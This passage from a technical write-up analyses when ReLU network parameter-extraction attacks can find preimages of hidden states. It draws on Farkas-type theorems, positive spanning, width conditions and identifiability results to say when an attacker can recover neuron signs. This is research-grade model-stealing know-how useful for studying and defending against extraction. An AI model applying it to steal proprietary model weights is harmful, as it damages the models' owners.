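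The state $(1, -1)$ has no preimage, because it would need $z = (3, -1)$. With more first-layer neurons than second-layer ones, $A_2 z = h - b_2$ has many solutions, and a negative entry in one of them proves nothing. Farkas' lemma covers this case. Either some $z \ge 0$ solves the equation, or some $y$ satisfies

$$A_2^\top y \ge 0 \quad \text{and} \quad y \cdot (h - b_2) < 0,$$

and never both. A vector $y$ of this kind puts the whole cone on one side of a hyperplane and $h - b_2$ on the other, and *Some Applications of the Hahn-Banach Separation Theorem* (2017) derives the lemma from exactly this kind of separation. For $(1, -1)$, the vector $y = (-1, 2)$ works, since $A_2^\top y = (0, 1.5)$ and $y \cdot (2.5, 0.5) = -1.5$. Linear programming finds whichever of $z$ and $y$ exists.

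### The condition for all small hidden states

To be sufficiently contractive at layer 2, the network must reach every hidden state in some ball around zero. Given an onto first layer, this happens if and only if

$$\operatorname{rank} A_2 = d_2 \quad \text{and} \quad A_2 u = -b_2 \ \text{ for some } u \text{ with every entry strictly positive.}$$

Such a $u$ is a layer output that makes the second hidden state zero while every first-layer neuron is active. From there, the attacker can slightly raise or lower each first-layer neuron's activation.

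To prove that the condition is enough, take a small $h$ and set $z = u + A_2^+ h$. Then $A_2 z + b_2 = -b_2 + h + b_2 = h$. The correction $A_2^+ h$ is small when $h$ is small, so $z$ stays positive, and the onto first layer can produce it. The argument also gives a distance. If $r_i$ is row $i$ of $A_2^+$, the correction changes entry $i$ by at most $\|r_i\| \|h\|$, so $z \ge 0$ whenever

$$\|h\| \le \min_i \frac{u_i}{\|r_i\|}.$$

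For the other direction, suppose the network reaches every $h$ with $\|h\| < \varepsilon$. Then for each such $h$, the vector $h - b_2$ is a linear combination of the columns of $A_2$. The differences between these vectors are too, and they span $\mathbb{R}^{d_2}$, so $A_2$ has rank $d_2$. To find $u$, let $\mathbf{1}$ be the vector of ones and choose $t > 0$ small enough that $\|tA_2\mathbf{1}\| < \varepsilon$. Some $z \ge 0$ then gives $A_2 z + b_2 = -tA_2\mathbf{1}$. Hence $u = z + t\mathbf{1}$ satisfies $A_2 u = -b_2$, and each of its entries is at least $t$.

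In the example, $A_2 u = (1.5, 1.5)$ has the solution $u = (1, 1)$, and

$$A_2^{-1} = \begin{pmatrix} 4/3 & -2/3 \\ -2/3 & 4/3 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Both rows have length $\sqrt{20}/3 \approx 1.49$, so the network reaches every state within about 0.67 of zero. No larger ball works. The point $(0.3, -0.6)$ lies at that distance, on the edge of the wedge, and anything further out in the same direction has no preimage. (If $d_1 > d_2$, the equation has many solutions $u$. Different ones can give different distances, and the true radius may be larger than any of them.)

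The radius limits the step size $\delta$ in the preimage test. Starting from $x_0 = (1, 1)$ with $\delta = 0.5$, the attacker finds preimages $(5/3, 2/3)$ and $(1/3, 4/3)$ for the first neuron's two states, and the same pairs with their coordinates swapped for the second neuron's. With $\delta = 1$ he fails, because the preimage of the state $(-1, 0)$ would have to be $z = (-1/3, 5/3)$, which has a negative coordinate. In these directions, $\delta$ can be as large as $0.75$, slightly more than the guaranteed radius.

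Both parts of the condition matter. If both columns of $A_2$ were $(1, 1)$ and the bias were $(-2, -2)$, then $u = (1, 1)$ would solve the equation, but every reachable state would lie on a single line. The entries of $u$ must also be strictly positive. With the original $A_2$ and the bias $(-1, -0.5)$, the only solution is $u = (1, 0)$. Zero then has a preimage, but $(0.1, -0.1)$ does not, because it would need $z = (1.2, -0.2)$, which has a negative entry.

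An attacker can check the condition before learning any second-layer sign, because the unknown factors in his copy don't change the rank of $A_2$ or the solutions $u$.

### Onto layers that still fail

If the bias changes to $b_2 = (1.5, 1.5)$ and everything else stays the same, both matrices still have rank 2, so each affine map is onto on its own. Reaching zero would require the first layer to output $(-1, -1)$, which is impossible because ReLU outputs are nonnegative. For this reason, Carlini and colleagues point out that onto layers are not enough.

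Here the reason for the failure is easy to see. The first neuron's value is $z_1 + 0.5z_2 + 1.5$, which is never below 1.5. Whenever the condition fails, something similar happens, although it may take a combination of neurons to show it. There is then a nonzero vector $y$ with

$$A_2^\top y \ge 0 \quad \text{and} \quad b_2 \cdot y \ge 0.$$

To derive it, note that $R$ is convex, meaning that it contains the line segment between any two of its points. If the network is not sufficiently contractive at layer 2, zero does not lie in the interior of $R$. The separating hyperplane theorem then supplies a hyperplane through zero with all of $R$ on one side, so some nonzero $y$ satisfies $y \cdot h \ge 0$ for every reachable $h$. Written out, this is

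$$y \cdot b_2 + (A_2^\top y) \cdot z \ge 0 \quad \text{for all } z \ge 0.$$

Setting $z = 0$ gives $b_2 \cdot y \ge 0$. If some entry of $A_2^\top y$ were negative, making the matching entry of $z$ large enough would break the inequality, so $A_2^\top y \ge 0$.

Conversely, any such $y$ certifies failure, because it makes the weighted sum $y_1 h_1 + \dots + y_{d_2} h_{d_2}$ non-negative for every input. The states $-\delta y$ with $\delta > 0$ can be arbitrarily close to zero, but they make this sum negative, so none of them has a preimage. Checking $y$ takes one matrix multiplication and one dot product.

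For the bias $(1.5, 1.5)$, the vector $y = (1, 0)$ is a certificate, since $A_2^\top y = (1, 0.5)$ and $b_2 \cdot y = 1.5$. This certificate uses only the first neuron, which is always active. Such a neuron has no critical points, so an attacker who looks for kinks would not find it. If the attacker has seen a neuron switch, that neuron takes both signs, so no certificate can use it alone.

A combination of neurons can still block him. With the bias $(-3, -1)$, each neuron in the example takes both signs. But $y = (-1, 2)$ is a certificate, because

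$$2h_2 - h_1 = 1.5z_2 + 1,$$

which is always at least 1. Whenever the first neuron is critical, the second has a value of at least 0.5, so no input makes both critical together. The attacker can still use Freeze or SOE, for instance at $x = (4, 4)$.

For this $A_2$, the five biases give the following results.

| Bias $b_2$ | Solution of $A_2 u = -b_2$ | Certificate $y$ | Hidden states near zero |
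|---|---|---|---|
| $(-1.5, -1.5)$ | $(1, 1)$ | none | all reachable within 0.67 |
| $(-1, -0.5)$ | $(1, 0)$ | $(-1, 2)$ | zero reachable, but no ball around it |
| $(0, 0)$ | $(0, 0)$ | $(1, 0)$ | zero reachable, but no ball around it |
| $(-3, -1)$ | $(10/3, -2/3)$ | $(-1, 2)$ | none within 0.44 |
| $(1.5, 1.5)$ | $(-1, -1)$ | $(1, 0)$ | none within 2.1 |

Results of this kind, in which exactly one of two systems has a solution, are called theorems of the alternative. *Exploring Continuous Tensegrities* (2007) attributes the relevant one to a 1915 paper by Stiemke. For any matrix $M$, either $Mu = 0$ has a strictly positive solution, or some $y$ makes $M^\top y$ non-negative and nonzero. Attaching $b_2$ to $A_2$ as an extra column gives the certificate above, except when $A_2$ lacks full rank. In that case, some nonzero $y$ makes every entry of $M^\top y$ zero, which also certifies failure.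 Gordan's 1873 theorem requires only that $u$ be non-negative and nonzero, which would not be enough here. *A Primal-Dual Convergence Analysis of Boosting* (2011) notes that both theorems and Farkas' lemma are special cases of a theorem by Motzkin.

### Zero biases and positive spanning

If $b_2 = 0$, the condition requires a strictly positive $u$ with $A_2 u = 0$. The tip of the cone is then at zero, so if the cone contains a small ball around zero, it also contains all positive multiples of the ball's points, which fill the whole space. A second layer without biases therefore either reaches every hidden state or misses some that are arbitrarily close to zero.

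Vectors span a space positively if their non-negative combinations reach every point of it. Mondal, Han and colleagues (2026) prove in *The geometry and classification of positive frames* that vectors that span a space also span it positively if and only if some strictly positive combination of them is zero. Positive spanning implies such a combination because each vector's negative is then a non-negative combination of them all. Moving all the terms of each equation to one side and adding the equations gives a combination equal to zero in which every coefficient is at least 1.

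The same result covers non-zero biases when applied to the columns of $A_2$ together with $b_2$. If a strictly positive combination of these $d_1 + 1$ vectors equals zero, dividing it by the coefficient of $b_2$ gives $A_2 u = -b_2$. So, given an onto first layer, the network is sufficiently contractive at layer 2 if and only if the columns of $A_2$ and the bias together positively span $\mathbb{R}^{d_2}$.

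Positively spanning $\mathbb{R}^n$ takes at least $n + 1$ vectors, one more than ordinary spanning (Hare and Song, 2015, *On the Cardinality of Positively Linearly Independent Sets*). With zero biases, the columns alone must positively span $\mathbb{R}^{d_2}$, so $d_1 \ge d_2 + 1$. A 256-neuron layer that feeds another 256-neuron layer without biases therefore always fails this condition. With biases, $b_2$ can serve as the extra vector, so equal widths are possible, as in the example with $b_2 = (-1.5, -1.5)$.

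Whether one extra neuron is enough depends on its column in $A_2$. Suppose the example had a third input and a third first-layer neuron that passes it on, with the column $(-1, -1)$ in $A_2$. Then $u = (2, 2, 3)$ gives $A_2 u = 0$, and the three columns positively span the plane, so every hidden state has a preimage whatever the bias. For example, $z = (0, 0, 1.5)$ maps to zero when $b_2 = (1.5, 1.5)$. With the column $(1, 1)$ instead, all three columns would point into the same quadrant, and some hidden states would still have no preimage when the biases are zero.

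When $d_1 = d_2 + 1$ and $A_2$ has full rank, all solutions of $A_2 u = 0$ are multiples of one vector, so the columns of $A_2$ positively span the space only if that vector's entries all share a sign. Random weights rarely meet this condition in a wide layer. Mondal and colleagues construct four vectors of equal length that span a three-dimensional space but do not span it positively, because their only linear relations are multiples of $(1, 1, -1, -1)$.

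If a set of vectors positively spans $\mathbb{R}^n$, some subset of at most $2n$ of them does too. *Exact Risk Ratios for Weighted Data Selection in Linear Regression* (2026) credits this bound to Davis (1954) and McKinney (1962). So when the columns leading to a 10-neuron layer positively span $\mathbb{R}^{10}$, the attacker can reach every hidden state using a fixed set of at most 20 first-layer neurons, with the rest kept inactive.

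He may want to keep some neurons inactive, for instance because he has not yet recovered their weights. Mondal and colleagues prove that a set of vectors still positively spans the space after any $s$ of them are removed if and only if every direction has a positive inner product with at least $s + 1$ vectors in the original set. In their example of five vectors in three dimensions, removing one particular vector leaves four that still span the space, but not positively.

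### When the first layer is not onto

Every second-layer hidden state can have a preimage even when the first layer is not onto. For example, a network with one input $x$ can have two first-layer neurons with values $x$ and $-x$, and a second layer that computes $\sigma(x) - \sigma(-x) = x$. Every second-layer hidden state then has a preimage, but the first layer is not onto because its two values always sum to zero. This network is sufficiently contractive at layer 2 but not at layer 1, where the attacker has to start.

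In this network, at most one entry of $z$ is positive at a time, so the attacker cannot choose the entries independently and the cone condition no longer applies. Testing whether a two-layer network is onto is also much harder in general. Froese, Grillo and Skutella (2024), in *Complexity of Deciding Injectivity and Surjectivity of ReLU Neural Networks*, proved that a network with an arbitrary first layer and a single second-layer neuron is onto if and only if the same network without biases takes both a positive and a negative value. Deciding whether it does is NP-complete, so no efficient method exists for all cases unless P = NP.

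Their proof starts from a graph whose edges carry positive or negative weights and builds a network with one input per vertex. For each edge, two first-layer neurons compute $\sigma(x_i - x_j)$ and $\sigma(x_j - x_i)$, which add up to $|x_i - x_j|$, and the second-layer neuron multiplies this sum by the edge's weight. Setting the input to 1 on some group of vertices and to 0 on the others makes the output equal to the total weight of the edges that leave the group. Froese and colleagues show that the output is positive somewhere if and only if some group has a positive total, and deciding whether such a group exists is NP-complete. The two neurons for an edge have opposite weights, so the first layer of this network is never onto. If it were, the attacker could set each neuron's output separately and would only need to check the signs of the second layer's weights.

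Being onto is stronger than being sufficiently contractive. For example, the hidden state $\sigma(x) - 1$ takes exactly the values at or above $-1$, so it covers a ball around zero but is not onto. For networks without biases, the two properties are equivalent, because scaling the input by a positive number scales the hidden state by the same number. The graph networks have no biases, so deciding whether a network with an arbitrary first layer is sufficiently contractive at layer 2 is also NP-hard.

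Exhaustive search is feasible when the network has few inputs. For one second-layer neuron, the method of Froese and colleagues checks at most $2d_1^{\,d_0 - 1}$ directions in the input space, which is 200 for two inputs and 100 first-layer neurons. For two or more second-layer neurons, they leave open how to characterise the onto networks, and they suspect that deciding whether a network is onto is even harder.

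## Conditions in deeper networks

From the third layer on, a preimage must pass through at least two ReLUs. The layer widths are the easiest thing to check, and they alone rule out many networks.

### The width chain

Suppose the hidden states of layer $j$ that have preimages fill some ball, whether around zero or elsewhere. Within one linear region, a small input change $\Delta$ changes the hidden state by

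$$A_j I_{j-1} A_{j-1} \cdots I_1 A_1 \Delta,$$

where $I_i$ is the 0-1 matrix of active neurons in layer $i$. The rank of this product is at most the rank of any factor, and the rank of $I_i$ is the number of active neurons in layer $i$. If some earlier layer, or the input, has fewer than $d_j$ coordinates, the product has rank below $d_j$ in every region. The reachable states then lie on finitely many flat pieces of dimension less than $d_j$, and these cannot fill a ball. A ball at layer $j$ therefore requires

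$$d_j \le \min(d_0, d_1, \dots, d_{j-1}).$$

The same argument shows that in at least one linear region, every earlier layer must have $d_j$ or more active neurons.

If the condition has to hold at every hidden layer, the widths must satisfy $d_k \le d_{k-1} \le \dots \le d_1 \le d_0$, which Carlini and colleagues give as a necessary condition. Requiring it at only one layer is less restrictive. In a 10-20-10-1 network, for example, the widths rule out a ball at layer 1 but not at layer 2. An attacker could try all $2^{20}$ (about a million) sign patterns at the first layer and still use preimages at the second.

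The chain is not sufficient, even if every affine map is onto. The two-layer example with bias $(1.5, 1.5)$ showed this, because one neuron's value never fell below 1.5. Deeper networks can fail even when every earlier layer satisfies the definition.

### A dead end at the third layer

To find a preimage of a hidden state $h$ at layer $j$, Carlini and colleagues work backwards. They look for a vector $z$ with $A_j z + b_j = h$ and no negative entries, treat $z$ as the hidden state of layer $j-1$, and repeat. The entries of $z$ must be non-negative because no ReLU outputs a negative number. But the earlier layers may be unable to produce a particular non-negative vector, so this requirement does not guarantee that the recursion can continue, although Carlini and colleagues write that it "ensures" this.

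Take the two-layer example with $b_2 = (-1.5, -1.5)$, which reaches every second-layer hidden state within about 0.67 of zero. Add a third layer with

$$A_3 = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad b_3 = \begin{pmatrix} -10 \\ -1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

For the third hidden state to be zero, the second layer must output $(10, 1)$. Both entries are positive, so the second hidden state must also be $(10, 1)$. The first layer must then output a vector $z$ with $A_2 z = (11.5, 2.5)$, and the only solution is $z = (13.67, -4.33)$. This is impossible because a ReLU layer cannot output a negative entry.

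All three weight matrices are invertible, all widths are equal, and the network is sufficiently contractive at layers 1 and 2. The backward step from layer 3 also gave a non-negative vector, $(10, 1)$. But this vector lies outside the wedge of second-layer hidden states, because when the first neuron's value is 10, the second's is at least 4.25. The reachable third state closest to zero is $(-1.3, 2.6)$, at a distance of 2.9.

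The attacker succeeds with the bias $b_3 = (-2, -2)$. The second layer must output $(2, 2)$, which requires $z = (2.33, 2.33)$. Every value of the third hidden state within about 1.57 of zero has a preimage.

Sometimes the attacker fails to find a preimage only because he chose the wrong intermediate vector. Suppose the third layer has a single neuron, which adds the two second-layer outputs and subtracts 11. To make this neuron critical, he could choose the output $(10, 1)$, which has no preimage, as before. He could also choose $(5.5, 5.5)$, which has the preimage $x = (4.67, 4.67)$.

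This affects the test that Carlini and colleagues propose for deciding which attack to use. They try to find a preimage on the recovered copy, which takes no queries, and turn to the exponential search if they fail. A failed attempt proves that no preimage exists only if it covered every possible choice. A successful attempt proves only that one hidden state has a preimage. A wrong verdict wastes the attacker's time but doesn't give him a wrong sign, because he can compute the hidden state of any candidate preimage and check it.

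### Layers of equal width

When layers 1 to $j$ all have width $d$, and the input has at least $d$ coordinates, the attacker has no choices to make and can test the condition exactly. He first needs $A_1$ to have rank $d$ and $A_2, \dots, A_j$ to be invertible. Then he works back from zero:

$$u_{j-1} = -A_j^{-1} b_j, \qquad u_{i-1} = A_i^{-1}(u_i - b_i) \quad \text{for } i = j-1, \dots, 2.$$

The network is sufficiently contractive at layer $j$ if and only if every entry of $u_1, \dots, u_{j-1}$ is strictly positive.

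If all entries of these vectors are positive, a small change in the target state changes them only slightly, so they stay positive and every small hidden state has a preimage. For the converse, suppose the network reaches every state in a ball around zero. A linear region has rank $d$ only if at least $d$ neurons are active in each earlier layer, which means all of them when the widths are equal. The inputs that make every earlier neuron active form a single convex region, and the network maps all other inputs to flat pieces of lower dimension. The image of the all-active region must therefore cover the ball, except perhaps for some points on those pieces. With the region's boundary included, this image is closed, so it contains those points too. In that region the backward steps have unique solutions, which must be non-negative for every state in the ball. If an entry were zero for the target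 $h = 0$, it would become negative for some nearby target, so every entry must be strictly positive at $h = 0$.

In the three-layer example, $u_2 = (10, 1)$ passes the test and $u_1 = (13.67, -4.33)$ fails. For the eighth hidden layer of the image classifier that Canales-Martínez and colleagues attacked, the test checks seven vectors of 256 entries each, or 1,792 inequalities.

A critical point at which every neuron in the previous layer is active would also help with weight recovery, since it reveals a neuron's whole signature at once. Carlini and colleagues considered searching for such points but rejected the idea because they do not exist in general. In a network with equal widths that is sufficiently contractive at layer $j$, they exist for every neuron of that layer, because any preimage of zero is such a point.

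### Why reachable sets stop being convex

If the first layer is onto, the reachable second-layer hidden states form a convex cone with a shifted tip. The next ReLU can make this set non-convex by mapping part of it onto the coordinate axes.

With the bias $b_2 = (-3, -1)$ from the two-layer example, the wedge extends to the left of the vertical axis, and the ReLU sets the first entry of every point in that part to zero. The input $(0, 0)$ gives the hidden state $(-3, -1)$ and the layer output $(0, 0)$, while the input $(4, 0)$ gives the output $(1, 1)$. The midpoint of these outputs, $(0.5, 0.5)$, is not a possible output because it would require the input $z = (3.67, -0.33)$, which has a negative entry. The outputs form a two-dimensional region with a short piece of the vertical axis sticking out of it.

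This takes away the simple proof of failure that was available at the second layer. There, whenever the network missed some states near zero, a single vector $y$ showed why: $y \cdot h \ge 0$ for every reachable $h$. Now let the third layer subtract 0.5 from each output, so that a third hidden state of zero needs the impossible output $(0.5, 0.5)$. The second layer can produce the outputs $(0, 0)$, $(1, 1)$, $(0, 1)$ and $(3, 2)$, which give these third hidden states:

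$$(-0.5, -0.5), \quad (0.5, 0.5), \quad (-0.5, 0.5), \quad (2.5, 1.5).$$

If $y$ has a non-negative product with both $(-0.5, -0.5)$ and $(0.5, 0.5)$, then $y_1 + y_2 = 0$. A non-negative product with $(-0.5, 0.5)$ then requires $y_1 \le 0$, and one with $(2.5, 1.5)$ requires $y_1 \ge 0$. The only vector that meets all four conditions is therefore $y = 0$, which proves nothing.

Each pattern of active neurons contributes one convex piece to the reachable set, so an attacker could examine the pieces separately. But the number of patterns can grow exponentially with the number of neurons, and deciding whether a state is reachable is computationally hard in general. When the layers have equal widths, only the all-active piece can contain a ball. If an earlier layer is wider than layer $j$, several pieces may together cover the states around zero. For example, the one-input network $\sigma(x)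 - \sigma(-x)$ reaches the positive numbers through one first-layer neuron and the negative numbers through the other.

### Some ball, a ball around zero, or the whole space

The image of a layer is the set of its hidden states that have preimages. It may contain a ball somewhere, contain a ball around zero, or be the whole space. Three networks with one input and one second-layer neuron show the difference.

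| Second hidden state | Image | Some ball | Ball around zero | Whole space |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\sigma(x) + 1$ | $[1, \infty)$ | yes | no | no |
| $\sigma(x) - 1$ | $[-1, \infty)$ | yes | yes | no |
| $\sigma(x) - \sigma(-x)$ | all real numbers | yes | yes | yes |

The definition of sufficiently contractive requires the layer's image to contain a ball around zero, and it is the only one of the three properties that depends on the layer's own bias. Changing $b_j$ moves the image without changing its shape. So if the image contains a ball anywhere, some choice of $b_j$ makes the network sufficiently contractive at that layer. In the three-layer example, changing the bias from $(-10, -1)$ to $(-2, -2)$ did this.

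Even the weakest property requires the width condition, because the proof of that condition uses only the existence of some ball. For the network to be onto, the columns of $A_j$ must also positively span the whole space for every layer $j > 1$, because these layers receive only non-negative vectors. This requires $d_{j-1} \ge d_j + 1$. If the network were onto, the preimage test would work from every critical point and with any step size.

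### The space of control

What matters for Freeze and SOE is how far small changes around one input $x$ can steer the layer. As before, let

$$\Gamma = I_{j-1} A_{j-1} \cdots I_1 A_1$$

be the matrix that turns a small input change into a change in the output of layer $j-1$. The space of control for layer $j$ at $x$ is the set of all vectors $\Gamma \Delta$. Its dimension, the rank of $\Gamma$, is the number of degrees of freedom. Since each $I_i$ depends on which neurons are active, the space of control varies from one linear region to another.

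In the three-layer example, the third layer's space of control can have dimension 2, 1 or 0, depending on the input. At $x = (2, 2)$, all four earlier neurons are active, and the attacker can change the third layer's input in any direction. At $x = (4, -1)$, the second first-layer neuron is inactive. Later layers cannot restore a direction that an earlier layer has lost, so although both second-layer neurons are active, with values 2.5 and 0.5, the attacker can move them only along the direction $(1, 0.5)$. At $x = (1, -1)$, both second-layer neurons are inactive and the attacker has no control.

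For almost all weights, control is as large as the number of active neurons permits. Phuong and Lampert (2020), in *Functional vs. Parametric Equivalence of ReLU Networks*, study what they call general networks, a class that excludes only exceptional choices of weights. One of their conditions is

$$\operatorname{rank}(I_l A_l \cdots I_1 A_1) = \min\{d_0, \operatorname{rank}(I_1), \dots, \operatorname{rank}(I_l)\}$$

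for every choice of 0-1 diagonal matrices. An attacker on a general network can therefore find his degrees of freedom by counting active neurons. If 50, 31 and 40 neurons are active in the first three layers and the input has at least 31 coordinates, he has 31.

By the width argument, if the image contains a ball, then $A_j \Gamma$ has rank $d_j in some linear region, where the attacker can move the hidden state in every direction. Conversely, if $A_j \Gamma$ has rank $d_j$ in a region, the image contains a ball, because the map is affine with full rank near any input inside the region and so reaches every hidden state close to that input's. This ball is centered on that input's hidden state, which may be far from zero. In the example with $b_3 = (-10, -1)$, $A_3 \Gamma$ has rank 2 at $x = (2, 2)$, where the third hidden state is $(-8.5, 0.5)$. Freeze and SOE have all the directions they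 require at this input, but no hidden state within 2.9 of zero has a preimage.

An attacker can combine the two ideas to prove that a network is sufficiently contractive. If he finds a preimage of zero at which no earlier neuron is critical and $A_j \Gamma$ has rank $d_j$, then the image of the surrounding region contains a ball around zero. A network can be sufficiently contractive without having such a point. For example, $\sigma(x) - \sigma(-x)$ reaches every real number, but its only preimage of zero is $x = 0$, where both first-layer neurons are critical.

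Canales-Martínez and colleagues expect Freeze and SOE to typically work only in the first few layers, because most networks are not contractive enough for the attacker to have essentially full control of every layer's input.

### PReLU networks

Chen and colleagues define the parametric ReLU with a slope $s > 0$ for negative values, and assume $0 < s < 1$ in their attack because almost all trained slopes fall in that range. With a positive slope, the activation function has an inverse, which leaves non-negative values unchanged and divides negative ones by $s$.

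The obstacles in the previous examples therefore disappear. If every weight matrix has full row rank, every affine map is onto, so the attacker can work backward through the layers one at a time and the whole network up to layer $j$ is onto. With a slope of 0.1 in the three-layer example, the required first-layer output is still $(13.67, -4.33)$, but the input $(13.67, -43.33)$ now produces it. Full row rank is also necessary, since a matrix without it confines the layer's hidden states to a lower-dimensional set. The width chain and full rank together are therefore necessary and sufficient for a PReLU network to be onto up to layer $j$.

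Chen and colleagues write the activation at each input as a diagonal matrix whose entries are 1 or $s$. This matrix is invertible, so if all the weight matrices have full row rank, the attacker has full control of every layer at every input.

These preimages do not reveal the signs, because the preimage test works only if the activation blocks negative values. ReLU does this by setting them to zero, which is also why some hidden states in a ReLU network have no preimage.

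### When a function determines its weights

Mathematicians have also used the same width chain to study whether a network's function determines its weights up to reordering and positive rescaling. A network with this property is called identifiable. The results assume the function is known and don't show how to compute preimages.

Phuong and Lampert consider widths

$$d_0 \ge d_1 \ge \dots \ge d_{L-1} \ge 2, \qquad d_L = 1,$$

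and a bounded, open and nonempty set $Z$ of inputs. They prove that for every such architecture, there is at least one network whose weights the function determines in the following sense: any general network with the same architecture that agrees with it on $Z$ has the same weights, up to reordering and positive rescaling. Besides the rank condition, "general" means that no neuron's value before the ReLU has a local maximum or minimum of exactly zero, and that no two neurons compute proportional functions on any of their linear regions.

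Their proof uses the kinks in the function, which form whole hyperplanes for first-layer neurons and usually bent surfaces for later ones. A later neuron may also produce a hyperplane that never bends, so it can be impossible to tell from the kinks alone which layer a hyperplane comes from. Phuong and Lampert construct a network in which each first-layer hyperplane starts a chain of bends running through all the later hidden layers. A neuron with that many layers depending on it can only be in the first layer. After identifying the first layer, they remove it and repeat the argument.

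The constructed network is also transparent, meaning that for every input in $Z$, each hidden layer has at least one neuron with a nonnegative value. This keeps every kink visible in the output. But sufficiently contractive networks must reach hidden states such as $(-\delta, \dots, -\delta)$ for every small $\delta > 0$, and in a transparent network, any preimages of these states lie outside $Z$.

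Bona-Pellissier, Bachoc and Malgouyres (2021), in *Parameter identifiability of a deep feedforward ReLU neural network*, give conditions that one can check for a particular network and a set $\Omega$ of inputs. At every hidden layer,

- the weight matrix has full row rank, so the widths cannot increase;
- each neuron is critical for some vector in the interior of the set of inputs that the layer can receive from $\Omega$;
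- wherever a neuron is critical, the later layers let a change in its output affect the network's output;
- the boundaries that the later layers create, traced back to the layer's input, do not contain a complete hyperplane within the interior of the set of inputs it can receive.

If two networks with the same architecture both satisfy these conditions and agree on $\Omega$, their weights are the same up to reordering and positive rescaling.

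The first two conditions together imply that the image of every hidden layer contains a ball, because a full-rank affine map sends an open set of layer inputs to an open set of hidden states. They do not imply a ball around zero. Bona-Pellissier and colleagues give an example with two inputs, in which the first layer returns its input unchanged and the second hidden state is

$$h = (z_1 - z_2 - 1,\; -z_1 + 2z_2 + 2).$$

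This network satisfies all four conditions when $\Omega$ is the whole plane. But $h_1 + h_2 = z_2 + 1$, which is at least 1, so no state within about 0.7 of zero has a preimage.

Another of their examples shows that preimages can exist when the weights are not identifiable. The network has one input and two hidden layers of one neuron each, and it computes $-\sigma(1 - \sigma(x))$. The first hidden state takes every real value and the second takes every value up to 1, so the network is sufficiently contractive at both layers. Yet $\sigma(1 - \sigma(1 - x)) - 1$ is the same function with different weights. Both versions have kinks at $x = 0$ and $x = 1$, but the first layer produces the kink at 0 in the first version and the kink at 1 in the second.

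Sometimes even the signs are ambiguous. One example has two inputs and three hidden neurons with weights $(0, 2)$, $(1, -1)$ and $(-1, -1)$, where all biases are zero and all outgoing weights are 1. Changing the sign of one neuron's weights changes the output by a linear function. Because the three weight vectors add up to zero, changing all three signs at once leaves the output the same. This cannot happen in a network with one hidden layer if that layer is onto and every outgoing weight is non-zero, because the weight vectors are then linearly independent and no combination of sign changes cancels out.

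Later results show that identifiability doesn't require the width chain. *Hidden Symmetries of ReLU Networks* (2023) covers the opposite case, in which every layer is at least as wide as the input. Grillo and Montúfar need only widths of at least two, and they compare each network with all others of its architecture rather than only with general ones. They also count the independent directions in which small weight changes can alter the function. The maximum is the number of parameters minus the number of hidden neurons. Each hidden neuron removes one direction because its positive scale is arbitrary. Its sign doesn't remove another, because a small change cannot flip it. For preimages, however, the width condition is necessary whatever the weights are.

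### Exact extraction of three-layer networks

Daniely and Granot (2021), in *An Exact Poly-Time Membership-Queries Algorithm for Extracting a Three-Layer ReLU Network*, prove that an attacker can recover certain networks exactly in polynomial time. Their three layers are two hidden layers and an output layer:

$$f(x) = u \cdot \sigma(A_2\, \sigma(A_1 x + b_1) + b_2).$$

The attacker does not know the widths. The theorem assumes the following:

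- The first layer is no wider than the input, $d_1 \le d_0$, and $A_1$ is onto.
- The network is in general position, with a parameter $\delta$ that measures by how much. Roughly, critical hyperplanes are not too close together near the critical points on the coordinate axes, and none is almost parallel to an axis. A tiny random change to the weights makes this true with high probability.
- For every non-negative input $z$ to the second layer, changing any single entry of $z$ up or down changes the output at a non-zero rate.

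The number of queries and the running time are then polynomial in the widths and in $\log(1/\delta)$.

Daniely and Granot use the onto first layer the same way the two-layer analysis does. Once the attacker has recovered this layer, he can make it output any non-negative vector, so he can query the rest of the network on any non-negative input. They therefore prove a separate theorem for networks with one hidden layer that accept only non-negative inputs. The algorithm in that theorem uses on the order of $d_0 d_1 \log(1/\delta) + d_0 d_1$ queries, where $d_0$ and $d_1$ are the input and hidden widths of the smaller network. With unrestricted inputs, $d_1 \log(1/\delta) + d_0 d_1$ are enough.

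No preimages of second-layer hidden states are necessary, because the attacker never finds out the second layer's signs. A neuron with the wrong sign differs from the right one by an affine function, so he lets his copy include an extra affine term:

$$v_0 \cdot \sigma(A_1 x + b_1) + c_0.$$

This term corrects all the wrong signs together. In a 784-20-70-1 network, the attacker solves for 21 numbers instead of trying $2^{70}$ sign patterns. The copy computes exactly the same function, but its first layer also connects directly to the output, so it does not have the original architecture.

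The assumption about non-zero rates rules out blocked neurons in the first layer, because the output responds to every first-layer neuron that is active. Daniely and Granot show that most weights satisfy this assumption when the second layer is much wider than the first, and $d_2 \ge 3.5\, d_1$ is enough. The 784-20-70-1 network meets that ratio but violates the width chain, so every ball of second-layer hidden states contains some that have no preimage.

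No network can satisfy this assumption and also be sufficiently contractive at its second layer. Being sufficiently contractive requires an input that makes every second-layer neuron slightly negative. At that input, all of these neurons are inactive, so small changes in the first layer's output don't affect the network's output, which the assumption forbids.

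## What random weights predict about width and depth

Whether a network is sufficiently contractive depends on its weights and biases. An attacker who knows only the layer widths can still calculate how likely this is by treating the weights as random numbers that are equally likely to be positive or negative. Two theorems from the 1960s give exact probabilities under this assumption. The extraction papers do not apply these theorems to preimages, so the formulas for networks below are new, unpublished derivations.

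### Two counting theorems

Wendel (1962), in *A Problem in Geometric Probability*, worked out how likely $N$ random points on a sphere are to lie in one hemisphere. In $d$ dimensions the probability is

$$P(N, d) = \frac{1}{2^{N-1}} \sum_{i=0}^{d-1} \binom{N-1}{i}.$$

The points can be vectors of any length, because changing a vector's length does not move it out of a half-space bounded by a hyperplane through zero. The theorem assumes that the vectors are independent, that each is as likely to be $x$ as $-x$, and that with probability one any $d$ of them are linearly independent.

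The formula also gives the probability of at most $d-1$ heads in $N-1$ tosses of a fair coin, as *Another look at threshold phenomena for random cones* (2021) points out. Under the same assumptions, random vectors either lie in a common half-space or positively span the whole space. For example, three random vectors in the plane lie in a half-plane with probability 3/4 (at most one head in two tosses) and positively span the plane with probability 1/4.

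Cover's theorem concerns fixed vectors. Take $N$ vectors in $\mathbb{R}^d$, any $d$ of them linearly independent, and put a plus or minus sign in front of each. Of the $2^N$ ways to do this, exactly

$$C(N, d) = 2 \sum_{i=0}^{d-1} \binom{N-1}{i}$$

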